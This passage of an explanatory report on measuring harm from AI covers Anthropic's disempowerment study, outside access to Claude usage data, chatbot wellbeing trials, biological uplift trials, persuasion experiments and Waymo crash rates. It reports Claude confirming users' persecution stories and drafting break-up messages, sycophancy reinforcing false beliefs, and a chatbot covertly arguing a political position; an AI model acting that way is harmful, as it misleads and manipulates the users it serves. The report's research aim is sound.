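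The October 2025 shares appear to be the latest that OpenAI has published for the whole of ChatGPT. A later OpenAI post on recognising context in sensitive conversations reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, but this again measures replies. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use. Showing whether a problem is growing, and not just how large it is, requires repeated estimates made with the same method.

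OpenAI has also begun to look for failures that its policies don't describe. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI explains how automated judges review millions of conversations in several languages, quote the evidence of a problem and describe its apparent effect on the user. Users had complained about some of the problems. Others showed only in a subtle change of tone, and some seemed to have gone unnoticed by the user. Starting from the effect on the user is a promising way to find harms that no rule covers, but the judges have only the text of the conversation, so the effects they report are guesses.

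### When a chatbot could distort someone's judgement

Some harm involves no crisis. For example, a chatbot might keep agreeing that someone's partner is manipulative until the person ends the relationship and regrets it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns like this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

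They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates this with someone deciding whether to quit a job:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude gives the person a false idea of how well they would suit other roles.
- **Value judgement distortion:** they begin to put job titles or pay ahead of the creative work they really care about.
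- **Action distortion:** they send a cover letter exactly as Claude drafted it, although it stresses qualifications they doubt and leaves out their real motives.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot directly confirm harm" from these transcripts.

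One Claude model first filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the chatbot and treating it as an authority. The table gives approximate rates for the three distortions and for vulnerability.

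| Rating given to the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

A conversation is rated severe for reality distortion if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. It is rated severe for value judgements if the user systematically handed moral questions over to Claude, and for actions if the user did the same with many decisions in different parts of life. Severe vulnerability includes acute crises and immediate danger. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for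 reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

Claude's overall rate may not apply to other chatbots, because it depends on what people use Claude for. Potential for moderate or severe distortion appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could have a much higher overall rate even if it gave the same answers as Claude. The figures also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted users over a week and Anthropic counted conversations. A vulnerable person who talked to a chatbot every night for a week would count once under OpenAI's method and seven times under Anthropic's.

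The severity ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, two people picking levels at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. Agreement within one level also includes conversations that a human called moderate and Claude called severe, although the severe rates depend on that distinction. The first filter removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise, and the severe rates are best taken as orders of magnitude.

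The descriptions of the conversations are more disturbing than the rates. Claude answered some users' stories of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the stories grew more elaborate. It told others that their partners were toxic and wrote complete messages for them to send. Users generally asked for these things and seldom objected. That makes the problem harder to fix than simple flattery, because a model would sometimes have to decline a request that is harmless in most conversations.

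The study found some signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, about 270, they seemed to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these are probably underestimates, because people who come to regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. The findings are based on a model's classification of what users typed, and the researchers did not interview users or follow up with them.

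Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before then, but the rise was gradual, so the new models can't explain all of it.

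A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The change may also have been only in who left ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so emotional conversations make up more of the remaining complaints. Nobody can separate these explanations with this data, so the trend is a reason to keep measuring but not yet evidence that Claude became worse for people.

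Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. People who have been misled don't usually know it, so a company that relied on satisfaction scores to detect this kind of harm would overlook some of the worst cases.

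Developers use human preferences to train their models, which could also make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. They gave it 32 possible replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering answers appeared, so the preference model did not push Claude towards them but did little to prevent them.

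### Letting outsiders ask the questions

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to count in these studies. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups make that choice: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

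None of the groups set out to count people harmed, but the Stanford results are relevant to how much judgement people hand over. More than half of the conversations involved delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction while Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. These findings are useful to weigh against the disempowerment study, although someone can keep control of a task without understanding the legal or financial advice they are adapting.

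In the early Oxford results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The direction of influence is unclear, since friendly users may also draw friendlier replies. METR's preliminary results from a study of Claude Code, a programming tool, suggest that newer models save users more time.

The contracts let the researchers publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out material that would help people break its usage policies, and to check accuracy. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also describes ways in which the research was less independent. The company picked groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and kept the final say over which data to share.

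Anthropic also removed or edited 1.9% of the open-ended categories in Stanford's results, 3.33% in Oxford's and 1.8% in METR's before handing them over. These categories described how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic told the researchers why it had withheld them. The reason is sensible and the amounts are small, but the company being studied decided what the researchers could see, and that arrangement would be harder to trust if the results were damaging.

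More fundamentally, nobody could check the answers against the conversations. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to infer each user's attitude to running. Since Claude has to answer, it might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Asking what went wrong in each conversation would likewise lead Claude to report a problem even where there was none. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable".

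Anthropic's own staff revise badly worded questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do that, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

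The labels can also exaggerate. Clio's instructions favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to find fault when researchers ask it to. A response that simply agrees with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic strongly advises against using these open-ended categories to calculate how common a harm is. It also notes that the original accuracy tests covered only conversation topics, not judgements of a user's feelings or a model's behaviour. The Oxford study depends on both kinds of judgement. The disempowerment study is more reliable in this respect because its ratings included a "none" option and the team compared them with human ratings.

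Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit of the results. Researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users and could not identify any, though they linked one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per category substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes that the audit was adequate and argues that protecting users will require formal privacy guarantees. The dispute matters for safety research because larger minimum groups make rare harms easier to miss, and a serious leak could end outside access.

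Other companies could do similar work. Annamalai and colleagues cite several providers that have built tools to analyse their own chat data, and researchers have used such tools to study education, the economy and health. But among the systems without formal privacy guarantees, they found only Anthropic's documented well enough to test. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions so other developers can apply the same definitions to their own chatbots. If developers did so, it would allow the first real comparison between companies.

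Even then, much AI use would remain uncounted. Anthropic's disempowerment study covered only its consumer service, and the outside researchers received no data from business customers or from companies that build products on Claude through the developer interface. A teenager's confiding conversation with a companion app that runs on Claude would appear in none of these figures, and probably only the company behind the app could count it.

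## What do experiments with human participants show about harm from AI?

Anthropic found a rise in potentially disempowering conversations in its logs during 2025, but could not determine the cause from the logs. Conversation logs have this weakness on most questions about harm. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot for an hour a day are lonelier than people who talk to it for five minutes. The logs would look the same whether the chatbot made them lonely, they were already lonely and wanted company, or a divorce caused both the loneliness and the long chats.

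Random assignment can separate these explanations because it spreads recently divorced people roughly evenly between the groups, along with traits the researchers didn't think to ask about. Unlike logs, the group without the chatbot shows what would probably have happened to the other group without it.

### Calculating an effect

The effect is the average outcome in one group minus the average outcome in the other. Uplift is the same calculation applied to success at a task:

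uplift = average outcome with AI − average outcome with ordinary tools

In an invented trial, 200 beginners sit a chemistry test marked out of 100. The 100 people with an AI model average 58 and the 100 with a search engine average 50, so the uplift is 8 points. Individual scores vary, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group, so some of that difference could be chance. The standard error, which measures how much chance variation to expect in the uplift, is √(20²/100 + 20²/100), or about 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 2.5 to 13.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

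If each group had only 25 people and the averages stayed the same, the standard error would double and the interval would run from −3.1 to 19.1. The researchers would report no significant difference, although the true uplift could be as high as 19 points. Such a result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence of safety, and AI developers have run some even smaller trials.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

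In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial of how ChatGPT affects its users' social and emotional lives. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has eleven authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three reply formats with three kinds of conversation. The AI replied in text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. People talked about whatever they liked, a personal topic set for the day (such as what they were most grateful for) or a non-personal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

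Four questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5), and compulsive use that damages other parts of life. Emotional dependence included distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

The assigned conditions made little difference. People who used either voice finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own topics. The largest of these effects was the engaging voice's reduction in dependence, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

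Even these comparisons reflect more than random assignment, because the main analysis adjusted for usage time. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed. If an appealing voice harms people by keeping them talking, that adjustment hides some of the harm.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest that holidays or the season could have caused them.

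More worryingly, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation, like the ones in conversation logs. Someone whose month went badly might well have talked for longer. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with the MIT team, also warns that these links are not causal.

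The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides very little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. A parallel analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group. OpenAI notes that an average across all users may not show effects on such a group.

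### Do later trials agree?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, which tested what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend people. The researchers altered the internal calculations of an openly available model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

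Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and increased their wish for future AI companionship by nearly as much. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or on loneliness and social connection. The confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect.

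Participants' attachment grew even as the novelty wore off. In the first session, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more develops this pattern. A developer that trains its models on ratings of single conversations would favour the warmer version and not detect the pattern.

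In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked the websites. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

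The drop in loneliness is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not company. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. A chatbot might therefore make people a little lonelier just by answering questions they would have asked someone else. Testing the chatbot's replies would not reveal that effect, because every reply could be faultless.

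The result is fragile, though. About 26% of the one-day group failed to complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and uneven drop-out can create or hide a difference this small. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after correcting for it, but they could correct only for what they knew about the people who dropped out. Everyone in the trial had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed the people most attached to AI.

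If time with a chatbot makes people lonely, the heaviest users in this trial should have benefited most from stopping. They didn't, although the people who had had their accounts longest did. Participants estimated their own daily use, so this result is not decisive, but it is a reason to doubt that long conversations caused the loneliness among heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

Evidence on dedicated AI companions is more limited. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with a companion or play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people, but a predictive link is weaker evidence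 of cause than a randomized trial.

In the trials, a few weeks of chatbot use generally had little effect on the average adult's wellbeing. The results for loneliness differed, perhaps because Zhao and colleagues compared AI use with almost no AI use, while Kirk and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a cold one. These averages don't rule out severe harm to a few people.

Delusions are harder to study because researchers can't ethically try to make someone psychotic, but they can test a milder version of the same process. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident without bringing them closer to the right answer, much as if they had seen only evidence that confirmed their guesses. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal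 Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation of a perfectly rational user. Together, the studies make it plausible that an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a false belief in a healthy person. However, a wrong guess in a puzzle is very different from a delusion, and neither study can show how often delusions result.

### Measuring whether AI helps people do harm

Uplift trials test whether a model would help someone harm others. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at MIT, argues that harmful capability uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. A benchmark can show that a model contains dangerous information, and testers who try to make it misbehave can show that it will reveal that information, but neither shows whether a person could act on it.

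OpenAI has said it will track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic and Google have made similar commitments. These commitments concern what people can do with a model, so tests of the model alone can't show whether a company has kept them.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing the AI working alone, people using ordinary tools, and people working with the AI. Without the AI-alone condition, researchers couldn't tell whether participants had contributed anything or just copied the model's answer.

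They divide the score with AI by the score without it, instead of subtracting. The ratio is easy to compare across tasks but can mislead on its own. It is 2 whether success rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, although the uplift is 1 percentage point in the first case and 40 in the second. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. Publishing the average scores with and without AI would let readers calculate the ratio or the difference.

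The table lists the developers' trials that the paper found, up to November 2025.

| Developer | Subject | Participants | Score with AI divided by score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological | 100, in groups of 25 | 1.15, not significant |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Not published | Not published, not significant |
| Meta | Cybersecurity | 62 internal volunteers | Not published, not significant |
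| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Biological | Not published | 2.1, significant |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | Biological | Not published | 2.5, significant |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5) | Biological | Not published | 1.97, significance not given |
| Anthropic (two other trials) | Biological and related | 30 and 24, in groups of 10 and 8 | Not published, not significant |

Anthropic's results are the most concerning. In the trial of Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, which suggests that newer models gave more help with the same task. But without the number of participants, readers can't judge how much of that rise is due to chance. The trials that found no significant effect are no more conclusive, because a trial with groups of 8 or 10 could easily miss a large effect.

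Biology trials with more participants are possible. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt a set of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The models had done well on biology benchmarks, but they did not help significantly more people finish.

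That result offers limited reassurance. Only nine people succeeded in total, so the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, meaning AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The study used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

The trial also shows roughly how much time such studies take. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended throughout. It ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Waiting for such a trial before every release would slow a company down considerably.

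Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge the problem of speed. They propose using the results of past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is high. This would be much cheaper, but it relies on the capability tests that uplift trials are meant to improve on. The prediction could also fail for a model that helps people in a new way, which is when a warning would matter most.

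The ethical objection is harder to answer. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute a safe task that requires similar skills. The paper proposes checking these substitutes by measuring uplift on both the safe task and the dangerous one, but researchers use substitutes because nobody should run the dangerous one. They would have to check the method on pairs of harmless tasks and assume that it also works for dangerous ones. The suggested minimum correlation of 0.25 is also low, since uplift on the substitute would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task.

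Given these limits, a finding of low uplift should count for little unless the trial was large, recent and close to the real task. The limits are not a good reason to rely on benchmarks alone, which also only stand in for a real attack and don't involve a person. The AI Safety Index already considers uplift trials when grading AI companies.

### Persuasion in an experiment and in ordinary use

Persuasion is easier to study than weapons because researchers can safely measure it directly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which AI models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did.

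In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI with stronger human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Each person talked by text with an AI model or a human who was trying to persuade them, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues and could win cash bonuses.

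The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI was also more persuasive than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

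AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a model could persuade people just as well with falsehoods.

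AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey five to ten months later. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the conversation has to arise naturally. The researchers built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. They then randomly assigned some of the voters to a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation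 at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question measure, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, just distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

The main obstacle was finding a chance to bring up basic income, which the chatbot mentioned in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument. This happened even though the researchers chose a topic related to work and money, paid people to have ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics when exposure proved low.

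Rare exposure only partly explains why the covert effect was smaller. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered at least one of the chatbot's arguments by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), roughly five times what Velez and colleagues found. A passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument, and the covert mentions had time to fade, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect was larger, at about 0.10 standard deviations, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

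A strong capability may therefore have only a small effect in ordinary use. Tests of persuasive skill measure how powerful the capability is when used, but its effect also depends on how often it is used. A company could try to increase the effect by having its chatbot raise politics more often, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

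The experiment covered one issue and used only a hidden instruction, so a company that trained its model to persuade might change opinions more. Even a shift of 1 point could decide a close election. Users may also raise a subject themselves, in which case the chatbot doesn't need to introduce it. Someone convinced that the neighbours are spying on them may bring it up every night, so the small effect of covert political argument is little reassurance about chatbots that reinforce delusions.

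## How do operators of self-driving cars and clinical AI measure injuries and errors?

A trial with a few thousand volunteers can't detect a harm that affects one user in a million. Operators of driverless taxis have a better chance of detecting rare harms, because their cars cover millions of miles a week and a serious crash usually leaves a record. Researchers can also use clinic and hospital records to check whether an AI system reduced mistakes.

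### Injury crashes per million miles

The main measure for driverless cars is the number of injury crashes per million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes this figure for the miles its cars drive without a human driver. The figure includes any crash in which someone is hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault. Dividing by miles is essential because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if its driving improves.

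Waymo needs a human benchmark to show whether the rate is good. It starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis mostly use, which excludes freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive within each county, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

Suppose human drivers in an invented city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their average is 4. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2. A fleet rate of 4.5 would be higher than the human average of 4 but 13% lower than the adjusted rate of 5.2.

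Crash rates for self-driving fleets and human drivers also have to use the same unit. An operator counts only its own cars, but the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make the fleet look much more dangerous than it is.

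Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below are calculated from the rates and reductions Waymo published. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
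|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% rarer for Waymo than for human drivers, and those involving cyclists were 86% rarer. The smallest reduction was 48%, for rear-end crashes, which made up 88 of the 183 injury crashes.

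### How reporting differences can bias the comparison

Human drivers often don't report their crashes, whereas a self-driving taxi company has sensors that detect crashes and a legal duty to report them. Waymo therefore raises its human benchmark for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police. It divides the police-recorded number by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, rather than 82% lower.

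Waymo does not correct for underreporting of crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries because it has no suitable estimate. Humans probably fail to report some of these crashes too, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage in avoiding them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that auto insurers fund, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and found that 22% met this standard. Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of those, over about 50 million miles of driving between 2021 and 2024.

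Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo itself calculated an 82% reduction in injury crashes, though it treated under-reporting differently and covered a different period. The close match is good evidence that Waymo's result doesn't come from its choice of method, although IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

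The results varied by city. Police-reportable crashes were 76% less common in Phoenix but only 35% less common in San Francisco, and 4% more common in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This helps explain the large number of rear-end crashes in Waymo's figures, since a self-driving car can do little about the driver behind it.

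Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers and their colleagues reach similar conclusions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes two of them. One covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. A later one extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims provide another check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo analyzed 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

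### What the critics dispute

Some critics question which drivers Waymo should be compared with. Impact NYC, a New York group, claimed that Waymo cars have a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than the city's existing for-hire cars. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Professional drivers are a reasonable comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says that no public data on these drivers' crashes and mileage cover a wide enough range of outcomes. Waymo's rate is also based on only about three serious crashes, so one or two more would change the result a great deal.

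Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars are empty and so have nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

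Empty miles also matter because people care about the risk of a trip, not just the risk of a mile. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is 64% below the human-driver benchmark of 3.77, compared with 82% below when all miles are counted.

Crash counts also leave out harms that happen without a collision. The head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, said in July that self-driving companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Waymo's figures don't count a patient who waits longer for an ambulance because a taxi is blocking the street, or children whom a taxi endangers but doesn't hit. Streetsblog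 NYC (2026) describes Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta passing school buses while children were getting off.

The results apply only to the places and conditions where Waymo has driven. Its cars have not encountered appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that they keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Insurers want more detail before they price driverless miles differently. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an insurance trade association, still sees a lack of credible data on claims, their causes and repair costs.

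### What companies must report about crashes

In the United States, outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts because NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021. The rule, called the Standing General Order, applies if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid a report by having the software hand over control just before impact.

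Under the version in force since June 2025, a company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed. For fully automated systems, NHTSA also requires monthly reports of less severe crashes that cause property damage above a set threshold. Companies previously had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so a fall in total reports after June 2025 is not evidence of safer driving.

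The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, which is a serious gap. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that the other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the kinds of crashes the companies' cars have, which doesn't require mileage. But a fleet with an ordinary mix of crashes could still crash far too often.

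NHTSA is considering a further rule and plans to identify ways to predict and track safety outcomes for automated vehicles, according to the federal regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office. The simplest improvement would be to require companies to publish their driverless miles. This would take little extra work, since they already need the figure to run their fleets.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

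Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to study them. Let λ be the number of deaths per mile of human driving. If a driverless fleet has the same rate, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. A fleet with no deaths therefore has to drive about 3/λ miles before anyone can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate.

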